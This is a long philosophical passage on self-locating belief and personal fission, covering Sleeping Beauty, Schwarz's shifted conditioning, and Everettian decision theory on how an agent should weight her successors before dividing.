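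Weatherson's main objection is that indifference confuses uncertainty with risk. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to assign each slot a particular probability. Nobody has good reason to assign particular probabilities to the price of copper in twenty years. Weatherson thinks Al's ignorance of who he is resembles the second case. Al should treat the two hypotheses alike, but he can do so without a precise credence in either, letting both range from, say, 0.2 to 0.8. Learning that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al can then make his belief about the coin imprecise too. In Weatherson's example, a man rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back. A woman who knows nothing about the horses hears that he has won. She now knows that the die shows the winner's number, and she may no longer be able to say that each number has a probability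 of one sixth.

He adds that the principle causes a problem if there are infinitely many duplicates with serial numbers. If a duplicate gives every number the same credence, that credence must be 0, because infinitely many equal credences above 0 would add up to more than 1. But then the credences add up to 0, even though the duplicate is certain to have some number. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further and argues that no way of assigning credences purely about one's location is ever rationally compelling. On her view, the credences people use in practice only encode their goals.

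Imprecise credences avoid these difficulties, but they leave it unclear whether Dr Evil should surrender. Indifference leads to a clear answer, though one that Elga himself finds uncomfortable. Dr Evil could have protected himself by making hundreds of duplicates in advance and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The Force could respond by making thousands more, so the fate of the Earth would depend on which side could make more duplicates.

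### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday night and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. She knows all this in advance, and every waking feels the same. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

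Halfers such as Lewis say that Beauty's credence in heads should be ½, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake and has since learned nothing about the coin. Thirders such as Elga say ⅓, because there are three possible wakings that she can't tell apart, and only one follows heads. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to ½ on Elga's view and to ⅔ on Lewis's.

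Red and Green resemble Beauty's two wakings after tails, except that both women continue from Ada as she was last night, while Beauty on Tuesday has already lived through Monday. A rule that bases present beliefs on earlier ones may therefore treat the two cases differently.

### Fred and the two moons

Schwarz (2015), in *Belief update across fission*, sets the problem in space. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons called Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a machine will scan and destroy his body and send a signal from which other machines will rebuild him. The signal will go only to Monday if a fair coin lands heads, and to both moons if it lands tails. Schwarz asks what Fred's successors should believe when they wake, not whether either of them is Fred. He compares this to designing intelligent amoebae, where the designer would have to decide what each half should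 believe after a split, whatever she thought about the identity of amoebae.

Several philosophers had proposed keeping ordinary conditioning for uncentred propositions and handling location separately. On this approach, an agent first extracts the uncentred part of her evidence, which is everything it implies about the world as a whole. She conditions on that, then works out where she must be in each remaining world without using her earlier beliefs about her own location. Schwarz calls this uncentred conditioning and argues that it goes wrong when an agent might divide.

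His main example comes from physics. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the universe, and the observer has a successor on every branch. Suppose a physicist has credence ½ in this interpretation and is about to make a measurement with two possible results, M and T. She thinks the two results are equally likely if there is no branching, so she has credence ¼ that there is no branching and the result is M, and credence ¼ that there is no branching and the result is T.

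She sees M. The uncentred part of her evidence is that someone sees M, which is true if the universe branches, or if it doesn't branch and the result is M. This rules out only the case where there is no branching and the result is T, so her new credence in branching is ½ / (½ + ¼) = ⅔. It would also have been ⅔ if she had seen T. Each further measurement of this kind doubles the odds of branching, so after ten of them she would think branching over a thousand times more likely than not, whatever she had seen.

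She can also lose money. Before the measurement, she considers the first bet below fair. After it, she considers the second bet fair, whichever result she sees.

| | Branching | No branching |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the measurement | −$3 | +$3 |
| Bet after the measurement | +$2 | −$4 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

Rachael Briggs had published an argument that no such pair of bets exists. Schwarz, in *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books*, traces the disagreement to her proof's assumption that exactly one of the things the agent might learn is true. That holds for "I see M" and "I see T", but "someone sees M" and "someone sees T" are both true if the universe branches. The physicist learned that she herself sees M, not just that someone does, and her mistake was to ignore this extra information.

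### Shifting belief to successors

Schwarz's alternative is to move the agent's beliefs forward before she conditions on what she learns. He calls it shifted conditioning. Where every position has exactly one successor, the rule is

P2(A) = P1(next A | next E)

where "next A" is true at a position if A is true at the position that follows it. The woman watching the clock is certain at nine that her next position is at 9:01, so a minute later she is certain that it is 9:01. If someone divides her credence 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 among three positions, she carries those numbers over to their three successors. If her new evidence then rules out the third, she is left with 5/9 and 4/9.

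The rule prevents the physicist's error. When an agent is certain that a proposition's truth-value will not change, her present credence in it is a weighted average of the credences she might have after learning something, so learning can't be certain to raise it. Schwarz also proves that bettors who follow the rule can't face a sure loss of the kind in the table, and that the rule minimises the expected inaccuracy of an agent's future beliefs.

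With several successors, this formula gives impossible results. Fred has credence ½ in tails, so his successors on the two moons would both inherit ½, and the successor after heads would inherit another ½. Schwarz therefore divides each position's credence among its successors, on the ground that "you can't bequeath more than you own". The share of position v's credence that goes to its successor w is a transition probability, τ(v, w). The shifted credence in w is

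S(w) = Σ P1(v) · τ(v, w)

where the sum runs over every position v in the same world, and the new credences are then P2(A) = S(A | E).

If the two successors after tails get equal shares, each of Fred's successors should wake with credence ½ in being on Monday after heads, ¼ in being on Monday after tails, and ¼ in being on Tuesday after tails, so heads and tails are still equally likely. A successor who then learns that he is on Monday should raise his credence in heads to ½ / (½ + ¼) = ⅔. The physicist's credence in branching now splits into ¼ for each result, so when she sees M, her credence in branching is ¼ / (¼ + ¼) = ½, as it was before.

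Schwarz points out a strange consequence when Tuesday is so far away that Fred's successor on Monday can toss the coin himself before the signal has to leave. The successor knows that he is on Monday and that the coin is fair, yet he should be two-thirds confident that it is about to land heads. A thirder avoids this by giving each of the three positions ⅓, so that learning "Monday" raises confidence in heads back to ½. But the thirder must explain why that confidence fell from ½ to ⅓ overnight, when Fred's successors learned nothing that Fred didn't expect. One of these oddities is unavoidable, because being on Monday is certain given heads and uncertain given tails. Learning it must therefore raise confidence in heads, which can end at ½ only if it started lower.

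The transition probabilities are norms for how a successor should divide the credence he inherits, not chances or anybody's degrees of belief. The rule doesn't determine them. Equal shares seem reasonable for Fred, but Schwarz allows unequal ones if survival comes in degrees and one successor is more of a successor than the other. Everettians need unequal shares, because quantum theory assigns each branch a weight and physicists treat these weights as probabilities. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories that give a result weights of 0.2 and 0.6. If the shares match the weights, seeing the result raises her credence in the second theory to 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75, just as it would if the weights were chances. Schwarz doubts that existing arguments show why the shares should match the weights.

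Someone who accepts Lewis's account of division may say that there are already two Freds on Sunday, each bound for a different moon. Each then has a single successor, and the first formula is enough. Fred must divide his Sunday credences between being one Fred and being the other. If he divides them in the same proportions as the transition probabilities, his successors should have the same beliefs as they would if there were only one Fred on Sunday. Schwarz thinks this model treats Fred as uncertain when he has nothing to be uncertain about.

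A different set of bets seems to count against Schwarz's own rule. On Sunday, Fred accepts a bet that wins $10 on tails and loses $9 on heads. In the morning, before learning where he is, each successor accepts a bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the total loss is 9 − 8 = $1. If it lands tails, two successors take the second bet, and the total loss is 7 + 7 − 10 = $4. Schwarz replies that three strangers could make the same bets and lose the same amount as a group, and nobody would accuse any of them of irrational beliefs.

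That reply is good if each successor cares only about his own winnings. If Fred and his successors care about their total, a successor should notice that his counterpart is making the same bet, and may want to decline. Whether he should count both losses depends on a dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Either way, the loss may come from how they value one another's money rather than from their beliefs about the coin. But this makes betting arguments in general a weaker test of beliefs after division. The argument against uncentred conditioning adds the physicist's first bet to only one successor's second bet. If both branches count in full, she loses $1 if there is no branching but gains $1 if there is, so her loss is no longer certain. The more secure objection to uncentred conditioning is that it makes her more confident of branching whatever she sees.

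### Meacham and Titelbaum

Meacham also moves beliefs to successors before conditioning, but he lets every successor inherit its predecessor's full credence and then scales these credences down so that they add up to 1. He considers two scaling rules. The local rule scales within each possible world, which preserves the credence in that world and gives Fred's successors ½, ¼ and ¼. The global rule scales all the positions together, which gives each successor ⅓.

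Meacham prefers the local rule because of his Learning Principle. Roughly, an agent's present credence in a proposition about the world should lie within the range of credences that the rule might prescribe to her successors. If Fred knows that the global rule will give him credence ⅓ in heads whatever happens, his present credence of ½ lies outside that range, so the rule violates the principle. Meacham makes an exception for beliefs about one's own location, since a rule may reasonably make people more confident that it is Tuesday as Tuesday approaches.

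Schwarz's objection to the local rule falls within that exception. It concerns a universe in which you might be any of three people, on planets X, Y and Z, with credence ⅓ in each. The person on Y is about to find out that it is Monday, and the person on Z that it is Tuesday. The person on X will divide, and one successor will find out that it is Monday and the other that it is Tuesday. Since all this happens in one world, the local rule gives each of the four successors ¼. Your credence that you come from planet X therefore rises to ½ and stays there whichever day you discover it is. Schwarz's rule keeps it at ⅓, because it divides the predecessor's ⅓ between the two successors on X.

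Schwarz and Elga also disagree about this example. Before the four successors discover the day, their positions may feel exactly alike. If so, Elga's principle gives each of them ¼, as the local rule does, because it considers only a successor's present evidence, which favours none of the four. Schwarz's gives ⅙ to each of the two on X and ⅓ to each of the others, because it also considers the credences carried over from the night before. Someone who values memory because it preserves what we have already worked out will find Schwarz's view more attractive, though it means giving unequal credences to positions that nobody can tell apart.

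Michael Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties* (2013) starts from a more general problem, that conditioning never lets anyone lose a certainty. People lose certainties when they forget things and when the time changes, and his framework covers both. As Schwarz describes it, Titelbaum's model lets an agent condition on a centred proposition if she is certain that its truth-value will not change. This rules out "It is nine o'clock" but allows "I am the Fred who is bound for Monday", provided Fred can entertain such a thought on Sunday. The model may therefore avoid the physicist's error, but only if one treats her two futures as separate possibilities from the start, which Schwarz's rule doesn't require.

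Titelbaum's theory supports the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty. *Titelbaum's Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty* objects that the theory supports the halfer answer after a change to the story that seems too small to justify a different verdict.

### Belief after a fusion

When Ada and Bea merge into Cora, shifted conditioning has two sets of earlier credences to start from. This causes no difficulty if Ada and Bea agree about everything. If they disagree, Cora would have to update from both sets, which she can't do. Schwarz sets fusion aside for this reason.

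Meacham proposes that Cora's credences should be a mixture of those she would have had as the successor of Ada alone and as the successor of Bea alone. If these are ⅓ and ½ for some proposition, hers may be anything from ⅓ to ½. He doesn't require the exact average, partly because that would conflict with the Learning Principle. Ada would know in advance that her credence would rise from ⅓ to 5/12 without new evidence to justify the change.

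Schwarz worries that a mixture of credences can waste information. Suppose a key is in the top, middle or bottom drawer of a desk, and Ada and Bea at first think the three equally likely. Ada discovers that it isn't in the bottom drawer, and Bea discovers that it isn't in the top one. Each now has credence ½ that it is in the middle drawer, so any mixture of their credences also gives ½, even though their combined evidence shows that the key is there.

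The problem goes away if Cora remembers both discoveries. She can then count them as her evidence, and conditioning either woman's credences on both gives the middle drawer a credence of 1. So Cora should pool the evidence first and use a mixture of the two women's credences only where they still disagree, as when Ada was always more inclined than Bea to trust strangers. Those disagreements need a separate rule because shifted conditioning doesn't determine how much weight each woman's outlook should get.

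Self-locating evidence needs more care. Suppose Ada knew "I am in the bed by the window" and Bea knew "I am in the bed by the door". Cora would contradict herself if she accepted both sentences as they stand, so she first has to turn them into beliefs about where Ada and Bea were.

Fusion also creates a problem for the global rule. Suppose the clinic tosses a coin and leaves Ada alone if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the clinic divides her into two women who wake in the dark, and later merges them. Under Schwarz's rule with equal shares, her credence in heads stays at ½ throughout. Under the global rule, it falls to ⅓ at the division and stays there after the fusion, because the merged woman inherits her predecessors' shared credence. If the clinic repeats the procedure without tossing the coin again, her credence in heads falls to 1/5 and then to 1/9. Ada's successor would become almost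 certain of tails without seeing anything. A thirder could avoid this by always basing her beliefs only on her current evidence. Her credence in heads would then fall to ⅓ at every division and return to ½ at every fusion.

### Where identity still matters

These rules let Red form beliefs about the coin and the colour of her room without first deciding whether she is Ada, but they require an account of whose beliefs she should start from. Meacham calls this relation epistemic continuity, and is drawn both to the view that it is personal identity and to the view that it is a natural psychological progression from one state to the next. If it is identity, and Ada is neither Red nor Green, then neither woman has a predecessor and the rules don't constrain what they believe. Red could wake up confident of heads for no reason. That seems wrong, since she has all of Ada's information about the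 coin, and it is a good reason to prefer a psychological or causal relation.

The choice of successor relation also affects the Sleeping Beauty problem. If Beauty's predecessor on Tuesday morning is Beauty on Monday night, Schwarz's rule, strictly applied, would make her certain on Tuesday that it is Tuesday, but her memory loss presumably prevents this. In an exchange below his post *How to change one's mind* (2008), Schwarz suggested that the details of the erasure matter. If the researchers make her Tuesday state a perfect copy of her Monday morning state, she is much like someone who divided on Sunday night and sent one successor a day into the future. On that reading, the halfer answer follows. He also accepted a critic's point that "successor" still needs to be defined. By 2015 he thought the answer depends on how an agent should revise her beliefs when she can't revise them in the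 best way.

Identity also remains part of what some beliefs are about. Red may wonder whether she signed the clinic's consent form. She knows that Ada signed it, and she remembers the pen and the desk. But whether she can truly say "I signed it" depends on whether she is Ada, and she can't learn that from any rule for updating credences.

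## Choosing before a division: how much weight each successor gets, from 1999

Ada has to answer the clinic tonight, before the division, when neither woman yet exists to be unsure which room she is in. The first formal theory of choices like hers came from the philosophy of physics, because on the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics people divide all the time.

### Branches and bets

Quantum mechanics can describe an electron as being in a superposition, a combination of states such as "spin up" and "spin down". Each state has a number called its amplitude. According to the textbooks, measuring the electron makes the superposition collapse at random into one of these states, and the Born rule gives the probability of each as the square of the size of its amplitude. But the equations that govern physical objects, including measuring devices, contain no collapse. In 1957 Hugh Everett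 proposed dropping collapse from the theory. Without it, the superposition spreads to the device and to the person reading it, so one branch of the universe contains an observer who sees "up" and another contains one who sees "down". In modern versions of this interpretation, branches are approximate patterns within the quantum state, and interaction with their surroundings (decoherence) keeps them from noticeably affecting one another. A branch's weight is the square of the size of its amplitude.

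Someone who accepts this theory and knows the electron's state before she measures it can be certain that each result will be seen by a successor of hers. Yet the evidence for quantum mechanics consists of results whose frequencies fit the Born rule, and people rely on the rule's probabilities to make decisions. If "up" has a weight of two thirds and both results are certain to occur, it isn't obvious what the two thirds could be a probability of.

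In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch proposed to answer this by asking how a rational person would bet. Decision theorists define probabilities in terms of preferences. If a woman would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it is sunny, she treats rain as more probable. Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she assigned a probability to every state of the world and maximised expected utility. Deutsch replaced Savage's states with branches. He considered games that give one reward to the successor who sees "up" and another to the successor who sees "down", and argued that a rational player must weight each reward by the squared amplitude of its branch. Savage's theorem allows two rational people to assign different probabilities to rain, but if Deutsch's argument works, they must assign the same weights to the outcomes of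 a quantum measurement.

### Successor weights

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, keeps Deutsch's mathematics but denies that the player is uncertain about anything. On her account, decision theory applies whenever an agent has to take several futures into account. Ordinarily she has to do so because she doesn't know which of them will be real. Before a division, all of them will be real, and she cares about each as her own. The value of an act A is then

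V(A) = Σ c_i · u_i(A)

where the sum runs over the agent's successors, u_i(A) is how well successor i fares if the agent does A, and c_i is that successor's share of her concern. The shares add up to 1. The formula has the same form as expected utility, with successor weights in place of probabilities. Greaves calls the full set of weights a caring measure.

The clinic treats Red and Green alike, so Ada has no reason to give either of them more than half of her concern. With equal weights,

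V(accept) = ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = +1

and declining is worth 0, so she should accept. She doesn't have to decide first whether she will be Red, Green or neither. Nor is she gambling, because she knows that one woman will lose 1 unit and the other will gain 3.

In a similar example from Greaves, you must decide just before a measurement whether to sign a form. If you sign, your "up" successor will have to eat olives, which you hate, and your "down" successor will get chocolate. If you don't sign, neither gets anything. If the olives are as bad as the chocolate is good, you should sign only if you care more about the "down" successor.

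Greaves starts from Parfit's Relation R, which supports caring about every successor but doesn't determine how much the agent should care about each. She therefore uses "R*-relation" as a placeholder for whatever matters in survival, and reads Deutsch's argument as an attempt to show that this relation holds in proportion to squared amplitude. This adds a good deal to Parfit's account, because two successors can be equally continuous with you psychologically even if one's branch has a hundred times the weight of the other's.

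### Why weights might have to equal squared amplitudes

David Wallace has developed Deutsch's argument in several papers. The simplest version is by Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he warns he may no longer endorse. Combined with Deutsch's treatment of unequal amplitudes, the argument has four main steps:

1. An atom will decay on one branch and not on the other, and the branches have equal weight. You may bet $1,000 on decay or against it. Immediately after the payment, a machine erases every trace of whether the atom decayed and which bet you made. Whichever way you bet, the universe then contains one branch where you have the money and one of equal weight where you don't. If you care only about having money to spend later, you should be indifferent between the bets.
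2. None of your successors cares about the erasure, so it shouldn't matter to you now. You should therefore be indifferent between the bets even if the machine erases nothing, which means giving the two branches equal shares of your concern.
3. Now suppose that "up" has weight ⅔ and "down" has weight ⅓. Add a device that splits the "up" branch into two of weight ⅓ by displaying one of two numbers that nobody cares about. There are now three branches of equal weight, and each should get a third of your concern.
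4. The extra split gave nobody a reward or took one away, so it can't have changed the value of the bet. The "up" branch must already have deserved two thirds of your concern before you added the device.

The same method works for any fraction, and a further step extends it to irrational weights. If a quantum measurement replaced the clinic's machine and gave the red room a weight of ⅔, the deal would be worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 3 = ⅓ to Ada, so she should still accept.

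Step 4 relies on branching indifference, the principle that a rational agent doesn't care about branching that leaves every reward unchanged. Someone who cares equally about every branch will reject this principle. She will say that "up" deserves half of her concern when there are two branches, and two thirds when the extra device makes three. Wallace objects that nobody could live by such a policy, because it would require her to keep track of every event that causes branching, including atomic decays she never notices, and to estimate how much branching each of her acts would cause for the rest of the universe's history. He compares her to a man who claims to want to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Since the man can do nothing to bring this about, it is doubtful that he really has the desire.

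A stronger reply is that there is no such thing as the number of branches. Greaves gives three reasons. First, the physics defines the set of branches only approximately, and drawing it slightly differently can greatly change the number that contain a given result. Second, the choice of how finely to divide the universe into branches is arbitrary. Third, branching is in general a continuous process. Changing how the branches are drawn or how finely they are divided does not affect the total weight of those that contain a result.

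Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, finds both replies incomplete. Our choices may affect how much branching occurs, since chaotic processes are a major source of it, and even an indeterminate number can be determinately greater than one. If God offered to create happy copies of everyone in our solar system in distant parts of the universe, then on many theories of population ethics we would have a reason to accept, even if we would never meet the copies. Wilson asks why copies on other branches should count differently.

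Step 2 relies on a principle of consistency over time. Roughly, if you have rationally settled on a strategy for a later time and you learn nothing relevant before then, you shouldn't abandon it when the time comes. Step 2 applies the principle in reverse, inferring that you should be indifferent now to whatever all your successors will be indifferent to. Wallace sees that the same reasoning could be used to argue that you should ignore weights. He imagines a dial that displays the weight of your branch. No successor would care what it displayed, because the weight would make no difference to her hopes, fears or fortune. He answers that in quantum mechanics no successor has a single weight to be indifferent to, because she can always describe her surroundings more or less finely, and each description has a different weight. This answer seems too quick. A successor who has seen "up" knows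 exactly which event she has seen and what weight the theory assigns to it, and she can still be indifferent to that number.

Another, simpler reason to doubt the principle in cases of division is that Red may no longer care about Green once they are awake.

Greaves accepts the argument's conclusion but denies that the argument compels anyone to accept it. Because a measurement is a physical process like any other, she thinks an agent needs some reason to ignore the details of how it happens. She recommends treating the rule that concern should follow squared amplitude as close to a basic principle of rationality, supported by the fact that no other systematic rule fits the physics. She points out that ordinary self-interest is no better justified. If someone asks why they should care about a later person who is psychologically and causally connected to them, there may be nothing more to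 say than that this is what self-interest is.

### Uncertainty about which branch

If a person about to divide can be uncertain about what will happen to her, branching indifference becomes much easier to defend. Adding the device in step 3 would be like having somebody roll a die in another room after your horse has won. It would give you one more thing to be uncertain about, but no reason to change your bet.

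Simon Saunders argued in 1998 that Ada should be uncertain. He ruled out oblivion, and thought she couldn't expect to become both successors, since we don't know what it would be to anticipate seeing two incompatible results at the same time. That leaves expecting to become one of them without knowing which. Greaves replies that he left out another possibility, which is that Ada can be certain of seeing red walls and certain of seeing green ones without expecting to see both together. To be uncertain, she would have to think there was some fact she didn't know. The question "What will my only successor see?" falsely presupposes that she will have only one, much as asking for an electron's exact position falsely presupposes that it has one.

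Saunders and Wallace later used David Lewis's shared stages to try to supply the missing fact, saying that each person who shares a stage is ignorant of which one she is. Peter Lewis and Paul Tappenden objected that neither person can refer to herself alone. Lu (2022), in *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, sets this dispute about language aside and argues that, on the usual reading of the proposal, there is nothing to be ignorant of. On that reading, saying that there are two people before the measurement only means that the present stage can be combined with later stages in two ways. There would be something to be ignorant of if two different mental states could depend on the same physical state, but Lu argues that this conflicts with physicalism unless one adds hidden variables to the theory.

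On Wilson's view, worlds diverge instead of branching. Before a measurement there are already many separate worlds, exactly alike so far, each with its own observer. The result will be "up" in some and "down" in others. Wilson treats each of these as a possible world and takes "actual" to refer to the speaker's own world, much as "here" refers to the speaker's own location. An observer can then know everything about the quantum state and still wonder which world is hers. Branching indifference also follows, because she wants the reward to be actual and doesn't care how many other worlds contain it. Wilson thinks the mathematics is neutral between overlapping and diverging worlds, and he prefers diverging ones because they make sense of probability. Lu replies that the distinction is superficial, since worlds are only approximate patterns in the quantum state and nothing in the theory determines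 whether two worlds that match up to a point share one stretch of history or have one each.

Even if Wilson is right about quantum mechanics, his account doesn't extend to the clinic, because Red and Green will wake in the same world, where they can meet, and only one woman will have been in the bed the night before. To make Ada uncertain, we would have to say that two of her were in the bed, which is Lewis's view.

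Another argument uses uncertainty without attributing any to Ada. If the lights are off in the morning and Red and Green follow Elga's principle of indifference, each will have credence ½ that she is in the red room, and so will value the deal at +1. Ada should then adopt the same policy tonight, by a principle of consistency over time. Greaves grants that this argument works but thinks it gives the wrong explanation. On her view, Ada should accept the deal because she cares about both women, and she would have the same reason if the lights were on.

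### Price and the spread of goods

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, agrees with Greaves that the agent isn't uncertain, but argues that this undermines the formula of maximising a weighted sum. All the outcomes of a division are real, whereas only one outcome of an ordinary gamble is, so an agent can have preferences about the whole collection, including how evenly good and bad things are spread across it. Price sees nothing irrational in an agent who cares about that distribution and so refuses to maximise a weighted sum, because decision theory doesn't determine what people should care about.

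In Price's main example, a shark has bitten off his leg at Bondi Beach, and a hospital offers to clone the other leg and attach the copy. The operation carries a small risk that he will lose both legs, which he thinks is worth taking. Then he learns that the surgeons will in fact clone his whole body and take the leg from the clone, who will wake up legless in another ward, where someone will show him the consent form that "he" signed. Price is much less happy to gain a leg in this way. Being certain that he will be the one with two legs doesn't reassure him, nor does learning that the other ward is on a branch of very low weight.

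The example challenges the idea that an agent can treat a branch of low weight like an outcome of low probability. In an ordinary operation, Price can ignore the man who might have lost both legs, because he is confident that this man will never exist. On a branch of low weight, the man does exist and is in pain. Price therefore asks what could justify caring less about him. Greaves's comparison with self-interest doesn't answer this, since ordinary self-interest never requires anyone to care less about the suffering of an actual successor merely because a physical quantity is small.

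Price suggests principles that an agent might prefer to a weighted sum. One is never to let any successor knowingly fall below a set level for the sake of a modest gain to others. Another is to object less to unequal good luck than to unequal bad luck. Someone who held this second principle might buy lottery tickets in a branching universe, because a trivial loss to most of her successors would make it certain that one of them won the jackpot. Someone who held the first might well refuse Ada's deal, because it makes Red worse off.

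Greaves has replied that a division differs from sharing goods among strangers because everyone who benefits is oneself. Price answers that decision theory concerns only what the chooser wants at the time of choice, whether or not the people affected are her later selves. That seems right as a point about decision theory, but a minimum level still wouldn't work in Everett's universe. Nearly everything a person does, even crossing the road to buy a newspaper, leaves some successor dead or badly hurt on a branch of tiny weight. Unless she somehow discounts for weight, she could hardly do anything. Ada has only two successors, so she can be more scrupulous.

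### The independence axiom

Price's objection also affects the independence axiom, which is one of the foundations of expected utility theory. It says that you should prefer A to B if and only if you also prefer

pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C

where pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The usual defence is that only one of the outcomes will happen. If C happens, it makes no difference whether you chose A or B. If C doesn't happen, it is irrelevant that it might have done. So C shouldn't affect how you rank A and B.

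That defence fails when p is one successor's share of your concern and C is what happens to the other, because C will happen as well. Wallace reports Adam Elga's example of a man who would rather be a physicist than a musician but who, if he is going to divide, would rather have one successor in each career than two physicists. Suppose that he values physics at 5 and music at 4. With equal weights, two physicists are worth 5 and one of each is worth 4½. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a weighted average of 5 and 4 can't exceed 5. His ranking of careers for one successor depends on what the other will be doing, and the formula can't represent that dependence.

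In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai made a similar point on the forum *LessWrong*. He argued that the independence axiom makes sense when a probability concerns which possible world is actual, but not when it concerns where in the world one is. Events at one location can affect events at another, or how much one wants them to happen.

Wallace replies to Elga that people have similar preferences even without division. For example, you might prefer tossing a coin for the last piece of chocolate to giving it to the friend you like better. This doesn't refute the axioms if you describe the outcomes more fully, since "Alice wins it in a fair toss" is different from "Alice gets it because I favoured her". He adds that a successor who had been assigned to music and had forgotten why would switch back to physics. Wallace concedes that neither reply may work for some stranger cases, but he thinks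 these are too contrived to matter for ordinary decisions.

When Ada divides, describing the outcomes more fully means she can no longer value each woman's life separately and then combine the values, because Red's outcome becomes "being a musician while Green is a physicist". She can still rank complete results that include both women. If she is also unsure whether the machine will work, she can apply ordinary expected utility theory to that uncertainty, and the usual defence of the independence axiom still applies there because only one complete result will happen. So the objection removes the main reason for thinking that a rational agent's concern for her successors must be a weighted sum, but it doesn't refute expected utility theory.

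### Copying without a physical measure

Ada's clinic uses an ordinary machine, and nothing in its operation corresponds to squared amplitude. Adrian Kent, a physicist critical of Everett's interpretation, has asked what agents should do in worlds that replicate without any such measure. Wallace argues that those agents would be in trouble.

His argument uses coins, but it also applies to the clinic. Suppose the machine copies Ada into Red and Green at midnight and copies Green again at one o'clock, so three women wake up. If Ada divides her concern equally at each division, Red gets ½ and the other two get ¼ each. If the machine had made all three women at midnight, each would have got ⅓. By morning the two procedures leave the same three women, apart from details that nobody cares about. Now suppose the deal takes 1 unit from Red and gives each of the other two women 3. It is worth −½ +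 1½ = 1 under the two-stage procedure and −⅓ + 2 = 1⅔ under the single-stage one. If Red lost 4 units instead, the deal would be worth −½ under the two-stage procedure and +⅔ under the single-stage one, so whether Ada should accept it would depend on the procedure.

Wallace concludes that life in such a world would be incoherent, because his principles force an agent to accept both sets of shares. Weights would solve the problem if they were additive, so that a branch's weight always equalled the total weight of the branches it split into. Red would then have one correct weight, whatever happened to Green afterwards. But there are no such weights in Ada's case at the clinic.

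She can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of his principles. She might let the order of copying matter, so that Red keeps half of her concern because the first division was between Red and Green. Or she might count only the women who wake up, and accept that Red's share depends on what the machine does to Green at one o'clock. The second option means giving up branching indifference, but that is less of a sacrifice at the clinic. The best argument for branching indifference was that branches have no definite number, which isn't true of the women at the clinic.

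### Summing, averaging and fixed shares

If Ada's choice affects how many successors she has, she also needs to decide whether having more of them gives her more to care about. Suppose the clinic lets one woman keep the old body and gives the others new ones. Ada can agree to no copies, one copy or nine, which would leave her with one, two or ten successors. The clinic pays a large fee for nine copies, and the woman in the old body keeps the money. The table compares three rules. The third always gives half of Ada's concern to the woman in the old body and divides the other half among the rest.

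| | One successor | Two successors | Ten successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they fare | 10 | 8 and 6 | 12, and nine at 3 |
| Sum | 10 | 14 | 39 |
| Average | 10 | 7 | 3.9 |
| Half to the old body | 10 | 7 | 7.5 |

Each rule gives a different ranking. Summing ranks ten successors first, then two, then one. Averaging reverses that order. Under the fixed share, one successor is best, and ten is better than two because the fee goes to the woman who counts for most.

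Summing and averaging always give the same answer about how to treat a given number of successors, because the sum is the average multiplied by that number. On either rule, Ada should accept the original deal. The rules can give different answers if Ada herself has to suffer before the division. Suppose each of her successors will suffer an injury of 1 unit unless Ada endures a pain of 3 tonight. On the summing rule, she should refuse the pain if she will have one or two successors, but accept it if she will have ten. On the averaging rule, she should refuse it however many she will have, because the average injury is always 1.

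Parfit's claim that a double success can't be worse than a single one counts against averaging. Suppose Ada could have a single successor at 10, or that successor and another at 9. Averaging makes the second option worse, 9.5 against 10, although it takes nothing from the first successor and adds a life that is almost as good. Giving each successor an equal fixed share has the same result. If averaging counts only the successors who remain, it also gives Ada a reason to want the worse-off of the two deleted.

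Summing avoids these results but can make copying too attractive. Eleven successors at 1 each would be better than one at 10, so a selfish person might have reason to exchange a good life for many poor ones. The rule also needs a fixed zero, which ordinary self-interest could do without. Fixed shares at least limit the effect of numbers, since the new bodies together get no more than half of Ada's concern, however many there are. But this rule needs a reason for favouring the old body, which is available to someone who thinks that the survival of the brain matters but not to someone who thinks that psychological continuity is enough. Each of the nine new women also counts for only one eighteenth, which invites Price's question again, because her pain is as real as it would have been if the clinic had made only one of her.

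### Claims gained by dividing

If the number of people affects what others owe them, an agent may be able to gain by dividing. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan show how the agent can gain even before the division. They write about impersonal morality, but the case also bears on how Ada should count.

Six people are about to share a pie cut into six slices. For each of them, the first slice is worth 32 units of enjoyment and every further slice is worth half as much as the one before, so a whole pie is worth 63. It seems obvious that each should have one slice. Then one of the six announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's account, those hundred people already exist and share her current stage, so there are 105 people at the table. If everyone takes one slice, total enjoyment is 105 × 32 = 3,360. If she eats the whole pie,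 the total rises to 100 × 63 = 6,300 and the average rises from 32 to 60. Whether the others want the greatest total or the greatest average, they should give her the whole pie, even if she will have forgotten it by the time she divides.

The argument combines three claims: several people can share one body before a division, we ought to maximise well-being, and we measure well-being by adding it up or averaging it over people. Briggs and Nolan think that those who want to keep the claim that we ought to maximise well-being should look hard at the other two. They argue that Lewis's method of counting people who share a stage as one won't help, because it gives only the number of people at a time, whereas a moral theory must assess well-being over all times.

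They also describe a machine that divides dying patients and leaves the resulting people in pain. Each of these people has a life slightly more than half as good overall as the undivided patient would have had. If the undivided life was worth 100, the two lives might be worth 51 each, for a total of 102. Anyone who aims at the greatest total should divide the patient, then divide both of the resulting people. The extra value is obviously illusory, because the happy years before the division count twice, once for each person.

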